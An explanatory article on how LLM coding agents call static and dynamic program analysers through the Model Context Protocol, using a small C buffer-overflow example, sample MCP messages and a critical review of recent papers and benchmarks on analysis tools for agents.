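# How LLM Agents Use Static and Dynamic Program Analysis Tools through the Model Context Protocol

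## What do static and dynamic analysis tell an agent that reading code does not?

Program analysis uses software to work out facts about other software. Compilers depend on it, editors use it to jump to a function's definition, and security teams use it to find exploitable bugs. Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. Dynamic analysis observes a program while it runs, or examines a recording of a run. For decades the users of both were human programmers, but language models now use them too, as part of coding agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and sees the result before choosing the next. Agents can use many analysers and debuggers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from November 2024 for offering tools to AI applications.

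An agent can read code without an analyser, and current models do this well. A small program helps show what an analyser adds. It takes a number from the command line and fills a buffer with that many dashes.

```c
 1  #include <stdio.h>
 2  #include <stdlib.h>
 3  #include <string.h>
 4
 5  int line_width(const char *text) {
 6      int n = atoi(text);
 7      if (n < 0) n = 0;
 8      return n;
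 9  }
10  void fill(char *buf, int size) {
11      memset(buf, '-', size);
12  }
13  int main(int argc, char **argv) {
14      if (argc < 2) return 1;
15      char *buf = malloc(16);
16      int width = line_width(argv[1]);
17      puts("drawing");
18      fill(buf, width);
19      free(buf);
20  }
```

The buffer holds 16 bytes and the code never checks the number against that limit, so any larger number makes line 11 write past the end. This is easy to spot when reading all twenty lines, but in a real codebase the three functions could sit in three files among thousands. *Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis* (Lekssays, 2026) describes this kind of bug, where one function sets the size, several layers pass the buffer along, and the unsafe write happens in a distant module.

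### Static analysis of the example

Text search is the baseline. A search for `size` returns only lines 10 and 11, because the same value is called `n` on lines 6 to 8 and `width` on lines 16 and 18. Whoever runs the search has to work out that all three names refer to the same value.

The syntax tree is the code as a compiler parses it, a nested structure in which `fill` contains a call to `memset` and that call has three arguments. A tool can use it to list every `memset` call whose length is a variable, while skipping the word `memset` in comments. The tree does not relate one function to another, but a call graph does, by mapping which functions call which. Here `main` calls both `line_width` and `fill`, so the graph leads from `fill` back to its caller. But the bug runs between `line_width` and `fill`, and the graph has no edge between them because neither calls the other.

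Control flow is the order in which statements can run, including branches. Line 14 may end the program early, and line 7 may reset `n`. Every path that continues past line 14 reaches line 18 without a comparison with 16.

Data flow is the movement of values through a program, here from `argv[1]` to `text`, `n`, `width` and finally `size`. GitHub's documentation for its analyser CodeQL distinguishes local data flow, within one function, from global data flow, across the whole program. Local analysis of `fill` cannot trace `size` back any further because it arrives as a parameter. Global analysis connects these steps across functions but takes longer.

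Taint analysis searches a program's data flow to check whether untrusted input can reach a dangerous operation. Someone names the sources (here `argv`) and the sinks (the length argument of `memset`), and the analyser looks for a path from source to sink. It also follows values computed from the input. On line 6, `atoi` turns text into a number, which is a new value, so a search that follows only unchanged values would stop there.

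A program slice is the set of statements that can affect a chosen point. The slice for line 11 includes the two helper functions, the argument check, the allocation and the two calls in `main` that carry the width. It omits the `puts` and the `free`, a trivial reduction in a twenty-line program.

### Running the example

A sanitizer is a set of checks that the compiler inserts into a program so that certain errors produce a report the moment they happen. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* covers memory errors such as out-of-bounds accesses and use of freed memory, and typically halves the program's speed. If someone builds the example with it and passes the argument 40, the report, shortened, looks like this:

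```
ERROR: AddressSanitizer: heap-buffer-overflow
WRITE of size 40
    fill   line.c:11
    main   line.c:18
0 bytes after 16-byte region, allocated by
    main   line.c:15
```

The sanitizer's six-line report gives the size of the write, the size of the buffer, the chain of calls and the place of allocation. The readable names depend on the build, so Trail of Bits' *Understanding AddressSanitizer* (2024) compiles its demonstration with debugging symbols and without optimisation. `line_width` does not appear in the report because it had already returned when the write happened. A report shows where the invalid memory access occurred, but the mistake that caused it may be elsewhere. In a bug that Lekssays's agent found in the image library libtiff, the sanitizer placed the bad read in one function, but the unchecked offset had entered the pointer arithmetic in that function's caller.

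A breakpoint is a marked line at which a debugger stops the running program for inspection. A breakpoint on line 11 shows that `size` is 40, and one step up the chain of calls shows `width` and the original argument. A breakpoint shows the program at only one moment, so the user needs some idea of where to stop. A recorded trace is a log of what happened during a run, for example that `line_width("40")` returned 40 and that `main` then called `fill` with 40. With a trace, the user can search backwards from the failure to where the value came from without running the program again.

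### Why both kinds of analysis go wrong

Static analysers have to approximate because no algorithm can decide every interesting question about how programs behave. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, lecture notes last revised in 2024) traces this limit to results of Turing and Rice. *Static and dynamic analysis* (Ernst, 2003) explains that analysers usually replace the program's real state, which has too many possible values to track, with a simplified model. A sound analyser's results hold for every possible run, but they may be too weak to be useful.

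This leads to false alarms. Suppose a programmer fixes the example by adding `if (n > 16) n = 16;` after line 7. A taint rule that checks only whether command-line input can reach `memset` still reports the path, because a number derived from the input still gets there. Semgrep's fast analyser considers all execution paths, including some that can never happen, and its *Data flow overview* tells users to expect both false positives and false negatives.

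The false negatives may surprise a newcomer more, because static analysis is supposed to cover all runs. Indirect calls cause a large share of them. If line 18 read `draw(buf, width)`, where `draw` is a variable that holds the address of a function, nothing on that line would identify `fill`, and the analyser would have to work out which functions the variable could hold. *Neuro-Symbolic Indirect-Call Analysis under Opaque Pointers* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly 58,000 such calls in version 5.1 of the Linux kernel. It also examines one in the web server nginx, where running the program revealed 25 real targets. A standard pointer analysis, which follows function addresses through the program, finds none of them, because the addresses pass through an array whose contents it cannot track. Matching by signature, meaning the types of the arguments and the result, finds all 25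 but also 16 false ones. The paper's own analyser raised the share of observed targets found from 0.77 to 0.98 across 14 C programs, while cutting the average list of candidates from 25.9 to 5.2.

Static call graphs of Python programs can also miss functions that run. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) examines the call graph that Joern, an open-source analyser, produces for the terminal recorder asciinema. The graph showed 123 of the program's 134 functions as unreachable from its entry points, but 113 of those 123 ran when the program was executed. The project's own integration script was enough to run 86 of them. In a second program, Sublist3r, 19 of 24 "unreachable" functions ran. The graphs lacked calls to classes and functions that the code passes around as values, and calls with no visible call expression, such as those that a `with` block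 triggers. Adding four missing edges made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. The two programs are not a representative sample of Python code, because the study looked at cases where Joern disagreed with a call graph built by hand. Still, using Joern's graph to filter out findings in unreachable functions would have discarded five of the six security findings in the two programs, and all five were in functions that ran.

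People also missed calls when reading the code. Those who built the manual graphs spent about ten hours per project, but their graph of Sublist3r still lacks 21 of the 87 observed direct calls. All 21 go through `self` to a method that a subclass overrides.

On Android, *Call graph soundness in Android static analysis* (2024) compared 13 static tools with actual runs of 1,000 apps and found that the tools missed, on average, 61% of the methods that ran, and that the more precise call graphs missed more. Results varied widely by tool in *Where Call Graphs Fall Short* (2026), which used a set of Android test apps. Two tools recovered about 15% of the calls recorded at run time, two others about 91%, and one, Androguard, all of them. The test did not check whether the extra calls in a graph could really happen, so a tool with a perfect score may also report many false calls. *In Defense of Soundiness*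 (2015) had already argued that practical whole-program analysers are unsound by design.

Dynamic analysis has the opposite weakness. It records what actually happened, but only in the runs it is given. The example finishes cleanly under AddressSanitizer with the argument 8, or any other number up to 16, so a test suite that never draws a long line will never reveal the bug. The same problem arose in the Sublist3r experiment, which ran without network access. The search requests failed, so the code that handles successful responses never executed, and the lack of dynamic findings about that code is no evidence that it is free of bugs.

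### The agent loop

An agent gets this information through a simple cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way. Suppose a user reports that the example crashes on 40.

1. The harness, the software around the model, assembles a prompt from its instructions, the definitions of the available tools and the user's request.
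2. The model responds with either a final message or a tool call, for instance a request to build the program with AddressSanitizer and run it on 40.
3. The harness carries out the call. The model itself executes nothing.
4. The harness appends the output, here the sanitizer report, to the prompt and queries the model again.
5. The model may now ask to see `line_width`, then to edit line 7, then to rerun. The cycle stops when it replies without a tool call.

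Everything an analyser reports to the model adds to a growing prompt. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can consider at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists what counts towards the limit: instructions, tool definitions, every earlier message, every tool result and the model's own output. Anthropic's current models have windows of one million tokens, and its older ones 200,000. A long session can fill the window, since, as Bolin notes, an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, even below the limit. A complete call graph of a big program is therefore a poor input for a model, even if it is correct.

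### The case for connecting them

Lekssays gives three reasons for putting analysis tools in an agent's hands. They recur throughout this field, and they are claims to test.

The first argument for analysis tools is that large repositories do not fit in the context window. Lekssays gives the example of GGML, a machine-learning library, and says it needs "hundreds of millions of tokens". That looks far too high. The same paper gives GGML's size as about 246,000 lines, which at roughly ten tokens per line is two or three million tokens. GGML and anything larger would still not fit in a window of one million tokens. A program of 50,000 lines would fit, though, so the argument for programs of that size has to rest on cost and falling accuracy.

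The second argument is that similarity search misses data flow. Many systems fetch code for a model by turning each snippet into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and returning the snippets whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A search about a buffer overflow might well return `fill`, but it is unlikely to return `line_width`, which mentions no buffer or write. The argument is plausible, but Lekssays supports it with case studies and did not run a similarity search on them for comparison. It also applies only to similarity search. An agent can search for `fill`, find its caller, and then open `line_width` without embeddings or an analyser.

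The third reason is that models write analysis queries badly. Joern has its own query language, which is rare in training data, and an agent that could write it fluently would not need ready-made tools. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) tested four open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on 20 analysis tasks over two Java projects. Queries that the models wrote directly gave the right result in 30% to 43% of trials. Almost all of them ran without an error, so wrong queries usually looked successful. When the models could instead call ready-made analysis tools in a loop, the three with usable data did worse, at 15% to 25%. Those models date from 2024 and are weak by the standards of late 2026, particularly at long chains of steps, so the ranking of the two approaches may well have changed. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, the stronger 2025 model in Lekssays's case studies, still got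 some queries wrong.

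## How does an agent call an analysis tool through the Model Context Protocol?

The harness, which carries out the model's tool calls, needs a way to reach each tool. Before MCP, developers often wrote a separate connector for every pairing of application and tool, so ten applications and twenty tools could need 200 connectors. MCP is a shared protocol, so each application implements the client side once and each tool implements the server side once, for a total of 30 implementations.

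David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created MCP at Anthropic, which released it in November 2024. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google announced support a month later. In December 2025 Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation fund that Anthropic co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software libraries, though downloads are a loose measure of use because automated builds also fetch the libraries.

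Programming editors had faced the same problem of connecting many applications to many tools. The Language Server Protocol (LSP) solved it by letting one language server, a program that answers queries such as "find all references", work with any editor that supports the protocol. Lossless Group notes that MCP's November 2025 specification credited LSP as its inspiration. LSP fixes a list of requests and defines what each answer means, whereas MCP defines only how to offer and call a tool and lets each server's author decide what its tools do. This works because the model reads each tool's description, so a client can offer the model an analyser that the client's programmers have never heard of.

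### Client, server and transport

The harness contains one client for each server it uses. According to the Model Context Protocol architecture page, the conversation stays with the application and a server receives only the information it needs. An analyser therefore receives a taint query without the reason for it. A user's instruction to ignore the test directory reaches the analyser only if the model includes it in an argument.

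The client and server exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a convention for calling functions through JSON text. A request carries an identifier, a method name and parameters, and the response repeats the identifier. The messages travel over either stdio (standard input and output) or Streamable HTTP. With stdio, the harness starts the server as a program on the same machine and writes to it directly. With Streamable HTTP, the client sends web requests to a server that may run anywhere. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the original design as a single application communicating with a local process over stdio. This suits an analyser because the source code is usually on the same machine.

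### One taint query, message by message

A hypothetical server wraps a taint analyser and offers two tools, `load_project` and `find_taint_paths`. Its messages follow the format on the *Tools* (2026) page of the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 specification. A user asks whether command-line input can cause a memory error in the dash-drawing program, now saved as `line.c`.

The client begins by sending a request with the method `tools/list`. The server replies with its tool definitions:

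```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [
      {
        "name": "load_project",
        "description": "Parse a source directory. Returns a project_id, which expires after 24 idle hours.",
        "inputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "path": { "type": "string" } },
          "required": ["path"]
        }
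      },
      {
        "name": "find_taint_paths",
        "description": "List data-flow paths from untrusted input to a dangerous call.",
        "inputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "project_id": { "type": "string", "description": "From load_project" },
            "source": { "type": "string", "description": "function:parameter" },
            "sink": { "type": "string", "description": "function:argument number" }
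          },
          "required": ["project_id", "source", "sink"]
        }
      }
    ],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "public"
  }
}
```

The last two fields tell the client how long it may reuse the list and whether others may share it. The harness then puts the tool definitions into the prompt in whatever format the model's provider expects. MCP is not involved in that step, and the model never handles a JSON-RPC message. Its prompt contains the tools' names, descriptions and argument schemas alongside the user's question.

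The model first calls `load_project` with the directory, and the server parses the code and returns the identifier `prj_8f2c41`. The model then responds with a second tool call, which consists of the name `find_taint_paths` and three arguments. The specification recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a call at this point. If nobody objects, the client wraps the name and arguments in a request. Over HTTP, the full message is:

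```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Mcp-Name: find_taint_paths
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "find_taint_paths",
    "arguments": {
      "project_id": "prj_8f2c41",
      "source": "main:argv",
      "sink": "memset:3"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
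      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": { "name": "my-agent", "version": "1.0" },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} }
    }
  }
}
```

Over stdio, only the JSON part travels. The server looks up the parsed project and runs the analyser exactly as it would for a human user. The server then packs the finding into a response:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
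  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "1 path in line.c: argv (16), atoi (6), return (8), width (16), fill (18), memset (11)"
      }
    ],
    "structuredContent": {
      "paths": [{ "file": "line.c", "lines": [16, 6, 8, 16, 18, 11] }]
    },
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

Once the harness adds this result to the prompt, the model has the six steps of the path and can open those lines or propose a check on `n`.

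The response holds the finding twice, as text in `content` and as data in `structuredContent`. If the tool declares an output schema, the structured data must match it. The protocol's maintainers acknowledge that allowing both forms has confused developers and led client and server software to behave differently. An analyser's author cannot be sure which form a given harness will show the model, so it is safest to put everything the model needs, including identifiers, in both.

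Servers report failures in two ways. If the client names a tool that does not exist, the server returns a JSON-RPC error, which the client may or may not show to the model. If the model asks for a nonexistent argument, such as `memset:4`, the server should return an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and a message such as "memset has 3 arguments". The client should pass this result to the model, because the model can often correct the argument and try again.

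### The July 2026 specification

Until July 2026, a client had to open a session before it could call a tool. Willison (2026) compares the old and new forms in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*. In the old form, one request initialised the connection and obtained a session identifier, and a second called the tool with that identifier in a header. The new specification removed the initialisation handshake and the session. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities in its `_meta` field. A client can optionally call `server/discover`, which every server must implement, to learn the server's capabilities in advance.

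Clients had never used sessions consistently. In *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, the proposal that removed sessions, Alexander (2026) found that ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one from launch until they closed. Almost no client resumed a session after a disconnection. An analyser that stored the parsed project in the session would have lost it before ChatGPT sent the taint query. In a desktop application, all open conversations would have shared one project, so loading a second codebase in one window could have replaced the first in another.

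Instead, a server that needs to remember something returns a handle, an identifier that the model passes back in later calls, such as `prj_8f2c41` in the example. The protocol has no special field or type for a handle, so it is an ordinary string. An agent can hold several handles at once, for example to compare a vulnerable version of a program with a patched one, whereas a session allowed only one item of each kind. An agent that delegates work to other agents can also load a project once and give each of them the same handle.

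Making the project an explicit argument also prevents a mistake that is hard to notice. Madabhushi (2026), in *MCP sessions are gone. Where should your state live?*, warns against tools that only change a hidden setting. With a `set_project` tool and a taint query that takes no project argument, two calls running at the same time could each select a different codebase. One would then return correct paths from the wrong program, and nothing in the result would show the mistake.

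The drawback is that the model has to copy the handle correctly every time. Alexander replies that models already do this reliably with file paths, commit hashes and similar strings, but gives no measurements. Long sessions pose a harder problem. A harness may replace the early conversation with a summary to save space, and if the summary omits the handle, the agent can no longer reach the project. A `list_projects` tool would let the agent find the handle again, and Madabhushi suggests returning a readable name with each handle so that the model does not have to choose between meaningless strings.

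### An analyser that keeps a codebase in memory

For a local analyser over stdio, little changes at first. The server process still lasts as long as the harness keeps it running, and any project it has parsed stays available in memory. Alexander nevertheless urges switching such servers to handles, because the application decides whether one process serves a single conversation or many.

The proposal's survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers, which a language model classified, suggests that the change breaks few of them. In 90%, the application code never referred to the session identifier, and only 2.5% stored application data under it. But stdio servers never had session identifiers, so the 90% would include an analyser that keeps one project in process memory. The survey therefore does not measure how many servers rely on such hidden state.

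For a remote analyser, the author must also decide how queries will reach parsed projects. Operators often run several copies of a server behind a load balancer, which hands each new request to the next copy. The July 2026 changes let any copy interpret any request, but copy B cannot answer a query about a project that only copy A has parsed. The author could keep parsed projects in storage that all copies share. The specification also lets the author mark the `project_id` argument with `x-mcp-header` in the tool definition, which makes HTTP clients repeat its value in a request header. The load balancer can then read the value and send the query to the copy that holds the project.

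The remaining option is to let copy B parse the code again. Under Madabhushi's test, state is in the wrong place if losing it makes results wrong rather than only requiring another round trip. A parsed codebase passes as long as the source has not changed, since the server can rebuild it, though this may take a long time for a large project. But agents constantly change source code. After the agent edits line 7, a project still in memory describes the old program, and a repeated taint query would report on code that no longer exists. MCP does not solve this problem, so the server's author has to tie each handle to a particular version of the files and make the server return a clear error when they no longer match.

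Some servers used to add tools to their list during a session, for example by offering query tools only after the agent had loaded a project. The new specification forbids this. The server has to list `find_taint_paths` from the start, and if a call lacks a valid handle, it should return an error directing the model to `load_project`.

### When the server needs the user, or more time

An analyser sometimes lacks information that only the user can supply. A C project may have several build configurations, each of which compiles different code. Servers used to be able to send the client a request of their own in the middle of a call. Under the new rules, which Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) sets out, every interaction begins with the client. The server instead ends the call with a result that lists what it needs. A reply to `load_project` might be:

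```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "build": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Which build should the analyser parse?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "config": { "type": "string" } },
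            "required": ["config"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "eyJwYXRoIjoi..."
  }
}
```

The client asks the user, then sends the original call again under a new identifier, with the answer in the `inputResponses` field and `requestState` returned unchanged. The server can store its progress in the `requestState` string, so any copy of the server can finish the job without a record of the first call. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) tells servers to treat the returned string as attacker-controlled input, because a malicious client could have altered it. A server may send such a question only if the client has declared support for it, as the example request did with `elicitation`.

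Whole-program analysis can run longer than a web connection stays open. Under the July changes, a client can no longer resume a broken response stream and has to send the request again as a new one, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. If the server hasn't saved its work, the analysis starts over.

Tasks, an official extension to the protocol, handles calls that take a long time to finish. The server replies at once with a result of type `task`, which contains a task identifier, a status and a suggested interval for checking back. The client then requests the status with `tasks/get` until the job has finished, and the last reply contains the result. If the client crashes, it can resume with the same identifier. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* explains that the extension is designed this way because many clients and intermediate machines impose time limits that make waiting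 impractical beyond a few seconds. The server decides for each call whether to create a task, but only for clients that declared the extension in that request. Support still varies between applications.

A task can have the status `completed` even if its tool call ended with `isError` set to true, for example because the analyser rejected the code. When an agent cancels a task, the server must acknowledge the request but need not stop the work, so the abandoned analysis may keep using the machine's resources.

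The July 2026 specification also deprecates three features, which will keep working for at least twelve months. Roots let a client specify which directories a server should work on. An analyser should now take a path as an argument instead, as `load_project` does. Sampling let a server request text from the client's model, for instance to sort warnings by importance. A server that needs this should now call a model provider itself. Logging is replaced by the standard error stream or OpenTelemetry, a general standard for monitoring software. The HTTP transport that preceded Streamable HTTP is also being phased out.

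### What MCP leaves to the analyser

MCP standardises how a result is delivered, but not its accuracy. If the analyser failed to resolve an indirect call, such as the `draw(buf, width)` variant of line 18, the server would return an empty list of paths with `isError` set to false. It would return the same message if a sound analyser had proved that the program has no such paths. The protocol has no field for how much of the program an analyser covered, which language features it skipped, or how often its warnings are false. An output schema can check that `lines` contains integers, but not whether they are the right ones.

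An analysis server can report such limits in its own fields or in plain text, and the model may take them into account, but the server cannot control how a client treats them. According to its documentation, the Model Context Protocol covers only the exchange of context and leaves applications to decide how they use models and manage that context. The same server may therefore be more useful in one harness than in another. Naming conventions also vary by server. One server may write a sink as `memset:3` and another as a query in its own language, so an agent that switches analysers has to learn the new conventions from the tool descriptions.

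The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated in August, includes plans to redesign tool results to resolve the confusion between text and structured data, and to let clients discover a server's tools gradually instead of loading the whole list. It also proposes running the HTTP transport over stdio, so that local and remote servers would share one design. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) sets 30 March 2027 as the target for the next version, with new releases every six months after that.

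## How is a static analyser turned into tools that an agent can use?

`find_taint_paths`, the tool in the example above, takes a source and a sink and returns a path. Real analysers are often harder to use. Joern, the open-source analyser behind the asciinema call graph, turns a program into a graph and answers queries written in its own language, CPGQL. Whoever connects Joern to a model has to decide how much of each query the model should write.

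The most direct design gives the model one tool that accepts raw query text. To check whether the number from `atoi` reaches the `memset` in the dash-drawing program, the model would write something like this:

```scala
cpg.call.name("memset").argument(3)
   .reachableBy(cpg.call.name("atoi")).l
```

The model can then ask anything the language can express, provided it knows the language.

A second design has the model fill in a typed form, which fixed code turns into a query. The form in Narasimhan's *Less Is More* would look roughly like this for the same question:

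```json
{
  "query_type": "data_flow",
  "source": { "kind": "call", "name": "atoi" },
  "sink": { "kind": "call", "name": "memset" },
  "output_columns": ["code", "lineNumber"]
}
```

A third design offers ready-made operations, such as listing a function's callers or slicing the program at a line, and lets the model call them one after another. `find_taint_paths` is one such tool. These operations resemble forms because every MCP tool has a typed schema, but a form produces the whole answer in one query, whereas here the model combines partial answers from several calls.

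Raw queries can fail at several stages. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns*, asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for a Joern query that detects a JavaScript vulnerability. The query first failed with a syntax error because it began with `code` instead of `cpg`. After the researchers fixed that by hand, it failed again because it used the operator name `assignment` instead of `<operator>.assignment`. Even a query that runs without errors can miss the vulnerable code.

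Some systems make the query language smaller. Joern and CodeQL each have several thousand functions, so Li, Yao and colleagues have one model select a core subset and show only that subset to the model that writes the queries. *Detecting Privilege Escalation in Polyglot Microservices via Agentic Program Analysis* (2026) examines 290 of CodeQL's own security queries, extracts the basic search operations they rely on, and gives these to the agent in the same form for every programming language. The agent can chain the searches, so it keeps some of the flexibility of a query language.

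### codebadger and the code property graph

codebadger, the MCP server that Lekssays built over Joern, takes the ready-made approach. Joern's central data structure is the code property graph, which joins a program's syntax tree, its control flow and a program dependence graph over one set of nodes. The dependence graph records where each value comes from and which conditions decide whether a statement runs.

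In the dash-drawing program, the call `fill(buf, width)` on line 18 is one node in this graph. Syntax edges lead to its arguments. Control-flow edges connect it to the `puts` before it and the `free` after it. Dependence edges lead back to the argument check on line 14, the allocation of `buf` on line 15, and the assignment of `width` on line 16. A single query can therefore find calls whose length argument is a variable (syntax) that comes from user input (data dependence), with no comparison guarding the call (control dependence).

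An agent starts by calling `create_cpg_session` with a local path or the address of a repository. The server runs Joern in a container, builds the graph, stores it and returns a `session_id` as a handle. On codebadger's repository page from November 2025, `generate_cpg` and `codebase_hash` have replaced `create_cpg_session` and `session_id`. The version in Lekssays's paper stores each graph under a hash of the source code, so a second request for unchanged code takes little compute.

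The tools fall into a few groups, and the table shows one or two from each.

| Tool | What the agent supplies | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| `get_codebase_summary` | the identifier | number of files, methods and calls |
| `list_methods`, `get_method_source` | a name or pattern | matching functions, or one function's code |
| `get_call_graph` | a function | its callers or callees, to a chosen depth |
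| `get_data_dependencies` | a variable and a line | where the variable's value comes from |
| `find_bounds_checks` | a buffer access | comparisons near it that might limit the index |
| `get_program_slice` | a call | the code that can affect that call |
| `find_taint_sources`, `find_taint_sinks`, `find_taint_flows` | function names | input points, dangerous calls, or links between them |
| `run_cpgql_query` | raw query text | whatever the query returns |

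Most of these tools are query templates. In codebadger's source code from February 2026, `find_taint_sources` takes a list of function names, joins them into one pattern, inserts the pattern into a fixed query and returns the first 200 matches. Each match includes its file, line and node number. The agent can pass the node number to `get_program_slice` to identify the right call when a line contains several.

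The tool in the last row of the table still gives the agent the raw query language. codebadger's documentation from February 2026 lists a new companion tool that supplies CPGQL syntax tips and fixes for common errors. By then, the interface had become less simple, growing from 19 to 27 tools in about three months.

### Backward slicing, step by step

Lekssays's slicing algorithm starts from one chosen point and works backwards. It keeps the slice found so far and a worklist of lines it still has to examine. At each step, it takes a line off the worklist and looks up the lines that supply its data and the conditions that decide whether it runs. It adds any new lines to both the slice and the worklist, and stops when the worklist is empty.

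The table follows it through the dash-drawing program, starting from the unsafe write on line 11.

| Line examined | Where its data comes from | Condition that governs it | New lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11: `memset(buf, '-', size)` | the call on 18 | none | 18 |
| 18: `fill(buf, width)` | 15 and 16 | 14 | 14, 15, 16 |
| 14: `if (argc < 2) return 1` | outside the program | none | none |
| 15: `buf = malloc(16)` | a constant | 14 | none |
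| 16: `width = line_width(argv[1])` | the return on 8 | 14 | 8 |
| 8: `return n` | 6 and 7 | none | 6, 7 |
| 6: `n = atoi(text)` | the call on 16 | none | none |
| 7: `if (n < 0) n = 0` | 6 | its own test | none |

The result is lines 6, 7, 8, 11, 14, 15, 16 and 18, the slice described earlier. It shows the model the only check on `n`, which tests just for negative numbers.

The pseudocode in the paper has a small ordering error. It adds the new lines to the slice first, then puts on the worklist only lines that are not yet in the slice, so it adds none. Followed literally, it would stop after the first row and return lines 11 and 18. Swapping the two steps fixes it. In the February 2026 code, `get_program_slice` follows data back only five steps by default, so the slice may miss the origin of a value with a longer history.

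### Taint search and the cap on paths

The taint algorithm in the paper collects the nodes that match the source patterns and those that match the sink patterns, then follows dependence edges forwards from each source. It saves each path that reaches a sink, up to a fixed maximum.

Without a cap, the number of reported paths could grow exponentially. If a value passes ten places in a row where it can take either of two routes, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths between the same source and sink, all describing one problem. But a cap also discards paths, and the choice seems arbitrary to the user. The algorithm examines sources one at a time, so a harmless source near the start can use up the cap before the search reaches a dangerous one.

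The February 2026 code returns at most 10 flows by default, and a search across functions examines only the first 30 calls that match the source pattern. The response's `total` field holds the number of flows returned, so an agent that receives 10 flows cannot tell whether the program has more. The tools that list sources and sinks handle this better, because they return a `has_more` flag when they reach their limit of 200.

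The same code also replaces the paper's algorithm with a much simpler test. To find a flow between functions, it looks for a function that contains a source call and also calls another function that contains a sink. It never checks whether any data passes between the two. Applied to the dash-drawing program, with `memset` as the sink, the test gives these results:

| Source pattern | Result | Correct? |
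|---|---|---|
| `line_width` | a flow through `fill` | yes |
| `atoi` | no flow | no, this is the bug |
| `puts` | a flow through `fill` | no, nothing uses the result of `puts` |

The search misses `atoi` because `line_width` does not call `fill`; `main` calls both. Every value above zero for the tool's `max_depth` argument runs the same query, although the argument seems to allow longer call chains. The tool's description notes that it detects calls to functions containing sinks, but a model would have to connect that note with the false results, because they look like any other taint finding. Lekssays's case studies used different tool names, apparently from an earlier version, so those tools may not behave this way.

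### Three case studies without a baseline

Lekssays ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 with codebadger in GitHub's Copilot agent, on three C and C++ projects.

The first task was a security audit of GGML, the machine-learning library. Its 1,151 files contain 8,667 methods and 198,006 calls. The agent requested a summary, listed 54 places that allocate memory and more than 300 potentially dangerous operations, and read code only around the suspicious ones. It also wrote its own queries to find allocations whose size involves arithmetic. The agent reported three main problems and twelve lesser ones. The main problems included size calculations that could overflow. Lekssays does not describe any test that confirmed the problems.

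In the second, the agent examined libtiff, which has 127,000 lines of code. Lekssays pointed it at one file and one class of memory error. The agent listed the functions that read image data, noticed an unchecked offset in a pointer calculation, and traced the offset back to a structure that the caller fills in. AddressSanitizer then confirmed an invalid read. The paper calls the bug previously unreported, but the agent was working on an older version of the code, and libtiff's maintainers had already fixed the bug in June 2025, in a commit whose title mentions buffer overflows.

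The third task was to repair CVE-2025-6021, a publicly catalogued integer overflow in the XML library libxml2. The agent had the original bug report, including the sanitizer output. It read the affected function, found its two copy operations, traced their lengths and requested a slice. When the sum of these lengths wraps around, the program allocates too little memory. The agent's first patch was close to the maintainers' patch.

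The case studies show that a 2025 model could operate such a server through a long investigation, but not that the server helped, because Lekssays never ran the same agent on the same tasks with only text search and file reading. In libxml2, the faulty arithmetic, the allocation and the copies are all in one function, which any agent could have opened. In libtiff, the file name was already in the prompt. Only the GGML audit covered too much code to read in full, and its findings are unconfirmed. Lekssays also mentions reporting two other vulnerabilities to maintainers, without naming the projects, and leaves a large quantitative evaluation to future work.

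The agent also wrote raw CPGQL in two of the three cases, GGML and libtiff. The ready-made tools reduced the need for the query language but did not cover every question.

### Raw queries, typed forms and tool loops compared

Narasimhan's *Less Is More*, from April 2026, tested typed forms alongside the raw queries and tool loops mentioned earlier. Each of its 20 tasks pairs a plain-English question with a hand-written CPGQL query that returns the correct answer. Seven tasks concern code structure, seven concern data flow and six combine the two. The four models attempted each task three times with each design. The table gives the share of attempts that returned the correct result.

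| Model | Raw query | Typed form | Tool loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43.3% | 58.3% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0% | 55.0% | excluded |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.7% | 35.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 35.0% | 15.0% |

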